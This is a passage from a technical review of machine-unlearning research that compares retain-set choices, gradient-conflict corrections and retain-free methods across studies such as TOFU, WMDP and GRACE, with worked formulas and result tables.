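Researchers also define neighbours differently. *OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024) accepts only people, and only if their Wikipedia page and the target's link to each other. Florence meets neither condition, because it is a city and, as Bushipaka and colleagues point out, Varchi's page links to it but its page doesn't link back. Requiring mutual links therefore leaves out something unlearning could easily damage.

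The term "general knowledge" is used just as loosely. The WMDP experiments used Wikipedia text for it, and Choi and colleagues used 50,000 general instructions. Bushipaka and colleagues used questions about popular people, many of which could also count as syntactic neighbours of questions about Varchi.

### Questions with the same form

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found that unlearning does more damage to a model's answers to questions that share the form of the forgotten ones than to questions that share their subject matter. Most researchers had expected the damage to depend on subject matter.

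Chang and Lee had models forget ten well-known people, including actors, singers, politicians and business leaders. They compared questions about people in the same profession, questions about people with mutual Wikipedia links (such as Emma Watson for J. K. Rowling), and questions with the same form about unrelated people. GPT-4o wrote the questions from Wikipedia, and Chang and Lee kept only those that the model under test could already answer. They ran a similar comparison on TOFU, with one per cent of its invented authors as the forget set, but left out linked people because these authors have no Wikipedia pages.

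To build the syntactic set for real people, they:

1. replaced names, dates and organisations in the forget questions with placeholders;
2. grouped questions whose remaining wording was similar;
3. took each group of three or more and filled its placeholders with people from none of the other sets;
4. checked that the model knew the answers.

Their similarity score for two masked questions $s_1$ and $s_2$ is

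$$\text{sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Turning "When was X born?" into "When did X die?" takes seven edits, and the longer question has 16 characters, so the score is 1 − 7/16, or 0.56. "What is X's date of birth?" scores lower against "When was X born?" even though it asks for the same thing. The score therefore measures shared wording more than grammar.

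Questions with the same form lost much more than questions about colleagues or linked people. Questions similar in both form and subject lost even more. Chang and Lee then used each kind of neighbour as the retain set. The syntactic set best protected questions of the same form, and it protected the other kinds at least as well as the alternatives did.

This is good evidence for including such questions when the forget set consists of short questions about people, but weaker evidence for other kinds of unlearning. A forget set of virology textbook passages, for example, has no repeated question form to match.

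### Why form matters

Further training on harmless data can bring forgotten answers back. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had concluded that this happens mainly when the new data concern the forgotten topic. But when Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave every dataset the same number of training steps and compared the best results in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, most of that pattern disappeared. After unlearning Harry Potter, even "lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as descriptions of the characters did.

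They then unlearned ten TOFU authors from Llama 2 7B and looked at questions asking for the authors' full names. They trained the unlearned model further on either other questions about the same authors or full-name questions about different authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the same authors' other facts brought back none of the names, while training on full-name questions about different authors brought them back within a few steps. The pattern was similar with NPO and with SCRUB, which moves the model's predictions away from the original's on the forget set and keeps them close elsewhere.

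When a TOFU question asks for an author's name, the answer consists of a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Yoon and colleagues measured the loss on each part separately and found that it rose faster on the stock phrase than on the name during unlearning. The model had mostly stopped producing the phrase, and any training that restored the phrase also brought back the name.

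This would also explain Chang and Lee's result. If unlearning suppresses the usual way of giving a birth date, it harms answers about everyone's birth date.

Training on questions about authors the model was supposed to keep restored the forgotten names after unlearning, but including such questions during unlearning, as Chang and Lee recommend, should make the forgetting more precise. A retained question such as "What is the full name of the author born in Taipei?" keeps the stock phrase in use, so the forget term has to act on the forgotten name itself. A developer can check this by briefly training the unlearned model on similar questions and asking for the forgotten names again.

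Varying the forget questions also helped. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased them into different forms, the names no longer came back after 50 steps of unlearning. The average score rose from 0.16 to 0.31 on retained TOFU authors and from 0.40 to 0.49 on real authors, and stayed at 0.61 on general facts. The model also forgot in fewer steps with the paraphrases, which probably explains some of the improvement.

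### Adding neighbours to general text

Choi and colleagues tested what neighbours add to a retain set of general text, which is easy to obtain. They built a dataset around 20 of the most popular people on Wikipedia, with ten neighbours each. Some neighbours overlapped, leaving 144 different ones, and the dataset has 90,954 retain questions. They unlearned one person at a time from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, using retain data that contained either general instructions alone or general instructions and the neighbours. They averaged the results over five unlearning methods.

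When the retain text was only general instructions, the models forgot roughly as well and scored about the same on eight standard benchmarks, but their "retain quality" was much worse. Choi and colleagues suggest that general data don't teach a model to distinguish forget-set questions from closely related ones. Prompts that mix the two kinds of question can also expose this weakness.

Half of the retain quality score comes from questions about the neighbours. The training data included other questions about the same people, but not the exact test questions. The experiment therefore shows that training on questions about someone's associates protects what the model knows about those associates. It doesn't show that the protection extends to associates missing from the retain set, and the benchmarks suggest that this training does little for general ability.

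### Direct, indirect and balanced sets

Bushipaka and colleagues made the most direct comparison of neighbour types. They chose 20 little-known writers and scholars, including Varchi, because removal requests rarely come from celebrities. They had 98 forget questions and 1,801 retain questions, of which 364 were about direct neighbours, 1,144 were about indirect neighbours and 293 were general. Llama 3.3 70B suggested people in the same profession and wrote the questions about them from their Wikipedia pages.

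They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all the questions, including the test questions, so that it knew the answers. They then unlearned the 20 people with gradient difference, NPO or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer. Each run made four passes through the retain set and repeated the forget questions as needed.

Each cell in the table gives a forgetting score and then a utility score, and higher is better for both. Both scores combine word overlap with the right answer, the probability of that answer, and similarity in meaning. The utility score comes from a separate test with all three kinds of retained question. The balanced set's size is estimated from its description, and the last row comes from a later experiment with the same training schedule.

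| Retain set | Questions | Gradient difference | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 0.30, 0.73 | 0.30, 0.73 | 0.30, 0.73 |
| Direct and general | 657 | 0.96, 0.34 | 0.57, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| Indirect and general | 1,437 | 0.89, 0.65 | 0.71, 0.77 | 0.60, 0.78 |
| Balanced | about 1,020 | 0.97, 0.55 | 0.57, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.74 |
| All | 1,801 | 0.97, 0.65 | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.63, 0.78 |

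Bushipaka and colleagues conclude that developers should combine several types of neighbour rather than rely on one. But they also write that the balanced set, with equal numbers of direct and indirect questions, "fails to achieve better" forgetting or utility. In their table, the balanced set had lower utility than the indirect set under gradient difference and NPO. Under DPO, it had slightly higher utility but much weaker forgetting.

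Other rows support combining neighbours. Adding indirect questions to the direct set raised utility under all three algorithms, by 0.21 for gradient difference, 0.05 for NPO and 0.03 for DPO. The full set did about as well as the indirect set or better, and forgetting clearly improved under gradient difference.

Both comparisons also change the size of the retain set. The indirect set is more than twice as large as the direct set, and the full set is larger still. A larger set meant more training, because the program paired every retain question with a forget question on each pass. Each forget question appeared about seven times per pass with the direct set, 15 with the indirect set and 18 with the full set. The higher utility could therefore come from variety, the number of examples or the extra training. Size alone may matter little. In *RA$^2$* (2026), a model scored about the same on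 MMLU with 25 distinct Wikipedia passages as with 500, although those passages were general text, not neighbours.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of a question's form from the effect of its subject. Bushipaka and colleagues told the question-writing model to use a standard question form, and the retain questions were on average 40 per cent similar to the forget questions, so all the retain sets contained some syntactic neighbours.

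A fairer test would compare retain sets of direct neighbours, indirect neighbours, and half of each. It would use the same number of questions, say 364, and the same number of training steps for every set, and report separate scores for each kind of test question. On the existing evidence, I would avoid using only direct neighbours, especially with gradient difference, but there is no good evidence that an even mixture beats indirect neighbours alone.

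### How often the model sees each question

A varied retain set helps only if training uses enough of its examples. TOFU pairs each forget question with one retain question, so five passes over 400 forget questions use at most 2,000 of the 3,600 retain questions, and repeats lower that number.

Bushipaka and colleagues compared four schedules, each with all 1,801 retain questions as the pool and four passes. Fixed 1:1 sampling uses the same 98 retain questions on every pass, while random 1:1 sampling draws a new 98 each time. Cyclic sampling goes through the whole pool and repeats the forget questions to match its length. Their own schedule, modular entity-level unlearning (MELU), does the same but pairs questions about Varchi only with questions about Varchi's neighbours, and pairs general questions with forget questions at random. The cells again give forgetting, then utility.

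| Schedule | Pairs per pass | Gradient difference | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1:1 | 98 | 0.36, 0.74 | 0.32, 0.73 | 0.37, 0.71 |
| Random 1:1 | 98 | 0.35, 0.73 | 0.36, 0.71 | 0.35, 0.72 |
| Cyclic | 1,801 | 0.97, 0.65 | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.63, 0.78 |
| MELU | 1,801 | 0.89, 0.70 | 0.82, 0.79 | 0.65, 0.79 |

With 1:1 sampling, the models hardly forgot anything, mostly because they had not trained for long enough. These runs had only 392 training pairs in total, compared with 7,204 for the other two schedules. Bushipaka and colleagues call 1:1 sampling ineffective, but when they extended the random version with DPO to 100 passes, or 9,800 pairs, forgetting reached 0.79 and utility 0.78. This result was close to MELU's, with more forgetting than cyclic sampling produced.

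MELU and cyclic sampling use the same number of pairs, so that comparison is fairer. With DPO, MELU produced more forgetting with almost no loss of utility. With gradient difference, it produced somewhat less forgetting but preserved somewhat more utility, and with NPO it made little difference. Bushipaka and colleagues suggest that related pairs give the model a steadier training signal, but they say they can't explain the result. They report no repeated runs, so MELU is worth trying but not yet established.

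### Selecting retain examples by their gradients

A developer needs to know what the target is related to in order to build a neighbour set. Often the developer has only a few unwanted outputs and a large mixed corpus, and has to find both the forget set and the retain set in that corpus.

*Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes RASLIK, a method that chooses both forget and retain examples. It computes the gradient of the loss on the unwanted output, $g_y$, and on each example in the corpus, $g_x$, then shrinks these gradients with random projections. Examples whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as $g_y$ go into the forget set, and those whose gradients point most nearly in the opposite direction go into the retain set.

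A small training step of size $\eta$ on a retained example changes the loss on the unwanted output by about

$$-\eta\, g_x \cdot g_y$$

If the two gradients oppose each other, the score is positive, and learning the retained example also makes the unwanted output less likely. RASLIK therefore picks retain examples that help with forgetting, but its rule doesn't ensure that they represent what the model should keep. An example unrelated to the target would have a gradient roughly perpendicular to $g_y$, so RASLIK would not select it.

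Liu and colleagues tested this choice by keeping RASLIK's forget set and drawing the retain set at random. They made eight comparisons, using two corpora, two models and two unlearning algorithms. The models had to forget either a habit of writing science fiction after the word "Howdy!" or facts about a virtual world. RASLIK's retain set improved forgetting in seven comparisons but retention in only five. With the OLMo 2 model and gradient difference, for example, it raised the retention score from 0.511 to 0.555 in the "Howdy!" task but lowered it from 0.299 to 0.272 in the virtual-world task. These results fit the idea that opposing examples mainly help the model forget.

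Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, try to make the retain set representative instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Average the gradients of a few unwanted examples to get a forget direction, $g_f$.
2. Take the corpus examples closest to that direction as candidates for forgetting, and choose a small group whose combined gradients approximate it.
3. Set all the candidates aside, and remove the forget direction from every remaining gradient.
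4. Sort the results into clusters.
5. Choose ten examples from each cluster whose gradients together approximate the cluster's average.

The third step computes

$$g_x^{\perp} = g_x - \frac{g_x \cdot g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}\, g_f$$

If the forget direction is (1, 0) and an example's gradient is (3, 4), projection leaves (0, 4). The example then looks identical to one whose gradient was (0, 4) to begin with, although only training on the first would lower the loss on the unwanted text. The projection makes the selection ignore the forget direction, but it doesn't exclude examples whose gradients point along it. Setting the candidates aside does exclude the most obvious of these examples.

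### GRACE's results

The GRACE experiments used two corpora. One mixed 100 passages related to Harry Potter with about 15,000 general instructions, and the other mixed 200 biosecurity questions from WMDP with 20,000 medical instructions. The retain sets had 100 and 200 examples. Bushipaka and colleagues compared GRACE with RASLIK and with a simpler method that retains the examples whose text is least similar to the target. The table shows utility on held-out questions, averaged over the two corpora. Before unlearning, Llama scored 0.67 on one corpus and 0.68 on the other.

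| Algorithm | Llama, text similarity | Llama, RASLIK | Llama, GRACE | Qwen, text similarity | Qwen, RASLIK | Qwen, GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.210 | 0.300 | 0.460 | 0.175 | 0.105 | 0.235 |
| SimNPO | 0.500 | 0.460 | 0.525 | 0.465 | 0.390 | 0.450 |
| NPO | 0.490 | 0.365 | 0.460 | 0.445 | 0.325 | 0.450 |
| RMU | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.265 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.305 |

GRACE had the highest utility in six of the eight cases, and forgetting was nearly the same for all three methods. Its largest gain was with gradient difference on Llama, and several of its other gains were small. The standard deviations in the paper's version of this table match the difference between the two corpora, so they don't measure how much the scores would vary between repeated runs.

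The other two methods choose retain examples because they are unlike the target, so the comparison shows that a representative sample usually works better than a sample of extremes. It doesn't include a retain set drawn at random, which would also be fairly representative and take almost no effort to make.

Utility here means performance on text like the corpus. With gradient difference on the biosecurity corpus, GRACE kept Llama's utility at 0.49, compared with 0.34 for RASLIK. Yet Llama's MMLU score fell from 52.7 to 23.7 per cent, about the level of guessing. With NPO on the same corpus, the MMLU score was 54.0 per cent. A retain set that represents a medical corpus well can still leave other subjects unprotected, depending on how much damage the forget term does.

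### Whether GRACE's clusters matter

Clustering is the step that is supposed to ensure variety, by preventing common kinds of text from dominating the retain set. Bushipaka and colleagues tested GRACE without it on Llama:

| Algorithm and corpus | Utility with clusters | Utility without clusters |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO, biosecurity | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO, Harry Potter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| RMU, biosecurity | 0.34 | 0.33 |
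| RMU, Harry Potter | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Clustering made no difference with SimNPO and hardly any with RMU, although the paper concludes that it contributes to the method's performance. Results varied more with the number of clusters. On the biosecurity corpus, utility was 0.54 with 5 clusters, 0.52 with 10, 0.57 with 20 and 0.52 with 50. These differences show no clear trend and look like noise, and the main experiments used the number that scored best.

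The test shows that explicit clusters added little to a selection rule that already discouraged repetition, not that variety is useless. Even without clusters, GRACE chooses each new example to account for what the earlier ones missed, so it tends to avoid near-duplicates. The paper also doesn't report how varied the retain sets were with and without clustering.

A swap test is more informative about retain sets in general. Using SimNPO on Llama, Bushipaka and colleagues combined the forget set from one method with the retain set from the other:

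| Forget set | Retain set | Utility, biosecurity | Utility, Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | GRACE | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| RASLIK | GRACE | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| GRACE | RASLIK | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| RASLIK | RASLIK | 0.48 | 0.44 |

With the forget set held fixed, GRACE's retain set raised utility by 0.06 or 0.07 in three cases and by 0.01 in the fourth. Changing the forget set had a smaller effect, between −0.02 and 0.03. Ko and colleagues' comparison of uniform and varied image data lacked this control. Here the choice of retain examples seems to matter by itself, since their number stays the same. But the two retain sets differ in how they relate to the forget direction as well as in how representative they are, so diversity may not explain the whole gain.

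### Generated text and measuring its variety

When no suitable corpus exists, a language model can write the examples. In *From Domains to Instances*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) do this for forget sets, using the model that is about to undergo unlearning. They measure variety with remote-clique, a score based on the average distance between examples after another model converts each one to a list of numbers. Their generated Harry Potter set scored about 0.05 higher than existing sets while using half as much text. Their program stops generating when new examples barely change the set's variety.

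They didn't test retain sets, but the same score and stopping rule could be useful for choosing them. A high score wouldn't be enough, because irrelevant or meaningless text can also be far from everything else. A set of questions on hundreds of subjects might score well even if every question had the same form.

The answers to generated retain questions need checking too. If the model can't already answer a question, training on it adds new information instead of preserving existing knowledge, and if the supplied answer is wrong, the model learns the error. Chang and Lee avoided this by discarding questions the model couldn't already answer. Choi and colleagues also removed near-duplicates, since several paragraphs of a Wikipedia page can lead to the same question.

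## Training with the retain set: amount, gradient conflict and doing without one

When the retain set is small, the model trains on each example more often during unlearning. If Ko and colleagues are right about overfitting, this repetition should do harm. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this on a language model in *RA²* and found little sign of harm.

They removed WMDP's biological and cyber knowledge from Zephyr, an open model with seven billion parameters, using between 25 and 500 distinct Wikitext passages as the retain set. Each smaller set was part of the larger ones, and every run used the same total number of passages, counting repeats. With the paper's main settings (250 updates of four passages each), the model would train on each of 500 passages twice, or each of 25 passages 40 times.

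They gave each model the ordinary MMLU test and three tests that add content related to the forgotten material to harmless questions. The first replaces one of the answer options with a term such as "SARS-CoV-2". The second puts a WMDP question before an ordinary MMLU question. The third adds a short label such as "biosecurity risk" to a question about an unrelated subject such as accounting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

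| Distinct passages | MMLU | Changed option | WMDP question first | Biosecurity label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.56 | 56.67 | 41.77 | 56.25 |
| 250 | 52.85 | 53.21 | 44.19 | 48.44 |
| 100 | 55.90 | 58.28 | 52.04 | 53.12 |
| 50 | 54.90 | 57.41 | 50.11 | 50.00 |
| 25 | 56.03 | 58.11 | 51.82 | 48.44 |

Retaining 25 passages gave almost as high an MMLU score as retaining 500, and scores didn't fall steadily as the set shrank. The 250-passage set gave the lowest score, even though it contains the full 100-passage set, which gave a higher one. In ten repeated runs of the main experiment, MMLU scores had a standard deviation of only 0.06 points, so the dip is probably not random variation between runs. The particular passages may have contributed to it, but each set has only one reported result.

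The other columns are harder to interpret. When a WMDP question came first, models trained with the smaller sets scored about ten points higher, but they may have forgotten less. When Ling and colleagues weakened the forget term in a separate experiment, the score on this test rose from 44.64 to 53.88, while accuracy on WMDP rose from 30.59 to 49.66 per cent. They don't report WMDP accuracy for the different set sizes. The scores in the last column are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test has only 64 questions. If so, the drop from 56.25 to 48.44 is five questions.

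These results are good evidence against the general claim that a small retain set makes a model overfit. They are much weaker evidence about a retain set with no variety, because even 25 Wikitext passages cover various subjects in many different sentences.

### Why 25 passages might be enough

RA² is also the name of the unlearning method in these experiments, and its design probably makes small sets safer. Like RMU, it works on the model's internal activations, but instead of pushing those on forget text in a random direction, it pulls them towards nearby activations from retain text, which the paper calls anchors. Its loss is

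$$L = \lambda_{\text{attr}}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \alpha_j\big(1-\cos(u, r_j)\big)\Big] + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\theta - h_{\theta_0}\rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is the activation for one token of forget text, the $r_j$ are the few anchors nearest to it, and the weights $\alpha_j$ are largest for the closest ones. The second term compares the model's activations on retain text, $h_\theta$, with those of the original model, $h_{\theta_0}$.

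Under RA², the original model has a retain loss of exactly zero, so training can't lower the loss further by memorising the passages. SalUn's retain term is an ordinary training loss, which a model can push below its starting value by learning what the retained pictures have in common. Repeating 25 passages 40 times under RA² only trains the model to stay the same on those passages. This removes one cause of overfitting, but the model can still change on everything else.

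Each passage also contributes many tokens, and the retain term applies to every one. The first eight batches, of four passages each, supplied 5,268 activations, or about 165 per passage, and at that rate 25 passages would supply about 4,000. The initial anchors also came from these eight batches, so even the run with 500 passages started with anchors from only about 32 of them.

When Ling and colleagues removed the retain term, the MMLU score fell to 26.8 per cent, about the level of guessing.

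Cutting the number of anchors from 5,000 to 512 hardly changed the MMLU score, but when a WMDP question came first, the score fell from 41.77 to 36.95. A developer who checked only MMLU could therefore miss the effect of a less detailed sample of retain text.

The forget term made a bigger difference than the amount of retain text. RMU and RA² scored almost the same on MMLU (56.5 and 56.6), but when a WMDP question came first, RMU scored 29.5 and RA² scored 42.2. The original model scored 55.9. In one example, both unlearned models answered "chlorophyll" when asked which pigment makes plants green. When a note about biosecurity came before the question, RA² gave the same answer, but RMU's began "This is a saaaa". Reversing the direction of the pull in RA²'s forget term while keeping the retain term lowered the model's score on the WMDP-first test from 43.0 to 24.0, with no loss on MMLU.

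### One image per class

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) had earlier found much the same with images. In *Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models*, they studied models that fill in the missing part of a picture, and made a model fail on 100 ImageNet classes while preserving 100 others. The full retain set had 100 images per preserved class. They then tried 50, 25, 20, 10, 5 and finally 1 image per class, repeating the images to keep the amount of training the same.

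They report only a small loss of quality even with one image per class, but they show it in a plot without exact figures, so it is hard to compare with other work. Their retain term also compares the model's internal representation of each picture with the original model's, so memorising the pictures again brought no benefit.

A retain set with one image per class still has 100 different images and covers every class used to test preservation. SalUn's nudity set had eight times as many images, but they all shared one caption. The number of examples and their variety are therefore separate choices, and the CIFAR-10 comparison of narrow and broad sets shows how much variety can matter when the number stays the same.

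Ko and colleagues changed the forget set as well as the size of the retain set, so their runs can't show whether overfitting comes from a lack of variety or from repetition. None of these experiments used a small uniform set, or a large uniform set of text. A useful test would compare sets of 25 and 500 passages, each in a single-subject and a mixed-subject version, with the same number of training steps and the same level of forgetting. Both single-subject sets should do badly if overfitting comes from a lack of variety, and both 25-passage sets should do badly if it comes from repetition.

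For now, a developer with limited time should probably cover more kinds of example before adding more of each kind.

### When the two gradients conflict

Even a well-chosen retain set has to compete with the forget term at every step. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Write $g_f$ for the gradient of the forget loss, which is low when the model has forgotten, and $g_r$ for that of the retain loss. If

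$$g_f \cdot g_r < 0$$

then a step that follows only one of them makes the other loss worse. This is gradient conflict. Most methods just add the two gradients, and whichever is larger tends to win.

Ko and colleagues correct for this with what they call the restricted gradient. When the gradients conflict, they remove from each one its component along the other, then add the results:

$$v = \left(g_f - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r\right) + \left(g_r - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}\,g_f\right)$$

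Suppose a model has two weights, with $g_f = (2,0)$ and $g_r = (-1,1)$. The calculation goes like this:

1. The dot product is −2, so the gradients conflict.
2. The forget gradient becomes (2, 0) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1), which is at right angles to the retain gradient.
3. The retain gradient becomes (−1, 1) + ½(2, 0) = (0, 1), which is at right angles to the forget gradient.
4. Their sum is $v = (1,2)$.

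A small step of size $\eta$ against $v$ changes the forget loss by about $-\eta\,(2,0)\cdot(1,2) = -2\eta$ and the retain loss by about $-\eta\,(-1,1)\cdot(1,2) = -\eta$, so both fall. A step against the plain sum of the original gradients, $(1,1)$, also lowers the forget loss by $2\eta$ but leaves the retain loss unchanged.

The correction matters more when the forget gradient is larger. If it doubles to (4, 0), the plain sum is (3, 1), and a step against it raises the retain loss by $2\eta$. The restricted gradient becomes (2, 3), and a step against it still lowers the retain loss by $\eta$. In general, the retain loss falls by $\eta\lVert g_r\rVert^2\sin^2\phi$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients. This doesn't depend on the length of the forget gradient, so even a very large one can't overwhelm the retain gradient.

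Ko and colleagues' restricted gradient guarantees that both losses fall if the step is small enough and the gradients aren't exactly opposite. Their description of it as the optimal update is too strong, because in the first example the plain sum lowers the total of the two losses further and also meets their condition that neither loss may rise. For steps of length $\eta$, the plain sum lowers the total by $1.41\eta$ and the restricted gradient lowers it by $1.34\eta$.

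### What the guarantee leaves out

Now suppose the model should also keep an ability that has no example in the retain set, and that the gradient of its loss is (1, −1). A step against $v$ changes this loss by

$$-\eta\,(1,-1)\cdot(1,2) = \eta$$

so it gets worse. With the plain sum, it wouldn't have changed at all. Here the correction protected the retained example at the expense of the one left out, much as partial coverage did in the example with four weights.

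Adding the missing example to the retain set wouldn't protect it here. Its gradient is the exact opposite of the first example's, so the two sum to zero, and any step that lowers the loss on one raises the loss on the other by the same amount. Real models have far more weights, so a step that lowers both losses is much more likely to exist. But the guarantee covers only the total retain loss, which can fall while the loss on some retained examples rises.

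The method therefore relies on the retain gradient representing everything the model should keep. Ko and colleagues diversify the retain data for this reason, arguing that training on many parts of what the model should keep makes the update direction more representative.

Their CIFAR-10 comparison of narrow and broad retain sets fits this explanation. The restricted gradient improved on gradient difference's remaining accuracy by more than twice as much with the broad set as with the narrow one, although the relative gains were similar. The narrow-set results also varied widely between the three target classes.

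In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, where all the methods used the same balanced retain set, the restricted gradient had a smaller effect. It raised remaining accuracy from 0.734 to 0.752 and improved FID from 14.09 to 9.81. The balanced set had apparently already prevented most of the accuracy loss.

### Gradient surgery and two later methods

Ko and colleagues point out that the formula for the restricted gradient is identical to that of gradient surgery, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020 for training one model on several tasks at once.

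*GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler correction for language models. When the gradients conflict, it removes the part of the forget gradient that would raise the retain loss and uses the rest. In the example, this turns (2, 0) into (1, 1). The step lowers the forget loss by $2\eta$ and leaves the retain loss unchanged, whereas the restricted gradient would lower the retain loss too.

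A batch contains only a few retain examples, so its gradient may be a poor guide to the whole retain set. GRU therefore keeps a running average:

$$\bar g_r^{(t)} = (1-\gamma)\,\bar g_r^{(t-1)} + \gamma\, g_r^{(t)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, for instance, the newest batch contributes a tenth of the change and earlier batches contribute the rest, so each step reflects more of the retain set's variety. But the older gradients were computed with slightly different model weights, so averaging over too many batches makes the estimate out of date.

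Wang and colleagues added GRU to gradient ascent, NPO, gradient difference and two other unlearning methods on TOFU, and report that it improved both forgetting and model utility throughout. When they used gradient ascent to remove five per cent of TOFU's authors from Llama 2 7B, GRU improved the logarithm of forget quality from −16.93 to −3.52, where zero is best. Gradient ascent and NPO don't use a retain set, so some of their improvement in utility may come simply from the retain data that GRU adds. The comparison with gradient difference is fairer because that method already uses retain data without GRU.

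The correction can also block forgetting. If the forget gradient is (2, −2) and the retain gradient is (−1, 1), they point in exactly opposite directions, and GRU's corrected gradient is zero. Wang and colleagues suggest drawing another forget batch when this happens. That should work if the conflict is specific to one batch, but probably not if the retain set contains many near-duplicates of the target. The same problem would affect the restricted gradient, which is another reason to leave near-synonyms out of a retain set.

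Patel and Qiu, in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, don't project the gradients at all. Their method, LUR, takes a trial step that lowers the retain loss, then measures the forget loss at the new weights:

$$\min_\theta\; L_r(\theta) + L_f\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_r(\theta)\big)$$

For a small trial step, this is approximately

$$L_r(\theta) + L_f(\theta) - \alpha\,\nabla L_f(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_r(\theta)$$

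The last term is lower when the gradients point in similar directions, so LUR steers the model towards weights where forgetting and retaining conflict less. Unlike the restricted gradient, it doesn't ensure that a given step lowers both losses.

When Patel and Qiu removed a random ten per cent of the training data from a CIFAR-10 classifier, LUR's scores differed from those of a retrained model by 0.89 points on average. The gap was 1.62 for Scissor Hands, which projects gradients explicitly, and 2.15 for SalUn. When they removed half the data, SalUn was closest to the retrained model, with a gap of 2.18 against LUR's 2.62. On Stable Diffusion, LUR removed Imagenette classes about as completely as SalUn and had a slightly better FID (0.98 against 1.22). However, FID doesn't measure text-image alignment, and Patel and Qiu didn't test LUR against Ko and colleagues' method.

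GRU and LUR both use the retain set to determine what to preserve, so neither can make up for a poor one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method "critically relies on the quality of retain data". They also note that TOFU's retain set consists of other invented authors, while a real developer would also want to preserve science, the humanities and general knowledge.

### Substitute retain data

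Developers sometimes can't keep the original training data, for example because a data-retention policy requires its deletion. Li and colleagues tested whether pictures from other classes could replace it. Their substitute set contained none of the classes they later used to measure preservation.

The table gives FID for pictures with a large missing area in the centre. Lower FID is better for the classes to keep, and higher FID is better for those to forget. The three models are a diffusion model, a generative adversarial network (VQ-GAN) and a masked autoencoder (MAE).

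| Model | Classes to keep, original model | Classes to keep, real set | Classes to keep, substitute set | Classes to forget, real set | Classes to forget, substitute set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 12.2 | 13.4 | 17.9 | 107.9 | 75.5 |
| VQ-GAN | 14.4 | 15.0 | 17.6 | 83.4 | 69.7 |
| MAE | 56.7 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 153.0 | 133.8 |

The substitutes gave worse results on both counts, but all three models could still fill in the preserved classes reasonably well. This shows that retained pictures can protect classes that aren't in the retain set. The substitute classes were chosen at random, so they were probably varied, and the experiment doesn't show whether substitutes from only a few similar classes would work as well.

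### Using no retain set at all

On Ko and colleagues' nudity task, ESD, which used no retain set, preserved text-image alignment better than SalUn with a single-prompt retain set, but worse than gradient difference with a varied one. Having no retain set may be better than having a bad one, although these methods also differ in how they forget.

Ling and colleagues show how much a retain term helps gradient ascent on language models, with results from MUSE-Books, a benchmark for removing memorised passages of books. Their table compares gradient ascent alone with two versions that add a retain term. One uses the ordinary training loss on retain text, and the other keeps the model's predictions on that text close to the original model's.

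| Model | Memorised text still reproduced | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.80 | 66.90 |
| No retain term | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary loss on retain text | 0.00 | 10.70 |
| Predictions close to the original | 16.00 | 37.20 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.21 | 69.10 |

The retain text helped in both versions, but neither came close to the retrained model. Keeping the predictions close worked much better than the ordinary loss. This may be partly because it made the model forget less, although the model reproduced only slightly more of the text it was meant to forget than the retrained model did.

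Wang and colleagues propose a method called TRU for cases where no retain data are available. It uses the forget set itself to decide what to preserve:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on one forget example, or a small batch of them, and record how the weights change. This change is called a task vector.
2. Adjust the task vector so that subtracting it from the model should not harm performance on the other forget examples.
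3. Repeat this for every example or batch, and scale the adjusted vectors to the same length.
4. Subtract their average from the original weights.

Two questions about different invented authors share a language, a question format and much ordinary vocabulary. Even if the model is supposed to forget both, protecting one while removing the other probably preserves the abilities both questions rely on and concentrates the removal on what is specific to each author. Diversified forget prompts seem to work in a similar way, by helping to separate the target from its context.

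The next table shows TRU's results on TOFU with Llama 2 7B. Each cell gives the logarithm of forget quality, then model utility.

| Method | 5% of authors removed | 10% of authors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −32.13, 0.63 | −48.59, 0.63 |
| Task vectors without adjustment | −22.13, 0.00 | −9.06, 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent | −16.93, 0.00 | −14.37, 0.00 |
| NPO | −10.91, 0.49 | −8.70, 0.29 |
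| TRU | −7.34, 0.53 | −4.92, 0.47 |
| Retrained model | 0.00, 0.60 | 0.00, 0.61 |

TRU was the best of the retain-free methods on both measures, and its lead over NPO in utility grew with the number of authors removed. It still lost between a sixth and a quarter of the original model's utility. On Phi-1.5, a smaller model, it led NPO in utility by only 0.03 or 0.04.

Wang and colleagues don't compare TRU directly with methods that use retain data. On the same task, with five per cent of the authors removed from Llama 2, gradient ascent with GRU and a retain set reached a forget quality of −3.52, better than TRU's −7.34. So TRU looks useful when a developer has no retain data, but there is no good reason to prefer it otherwise.

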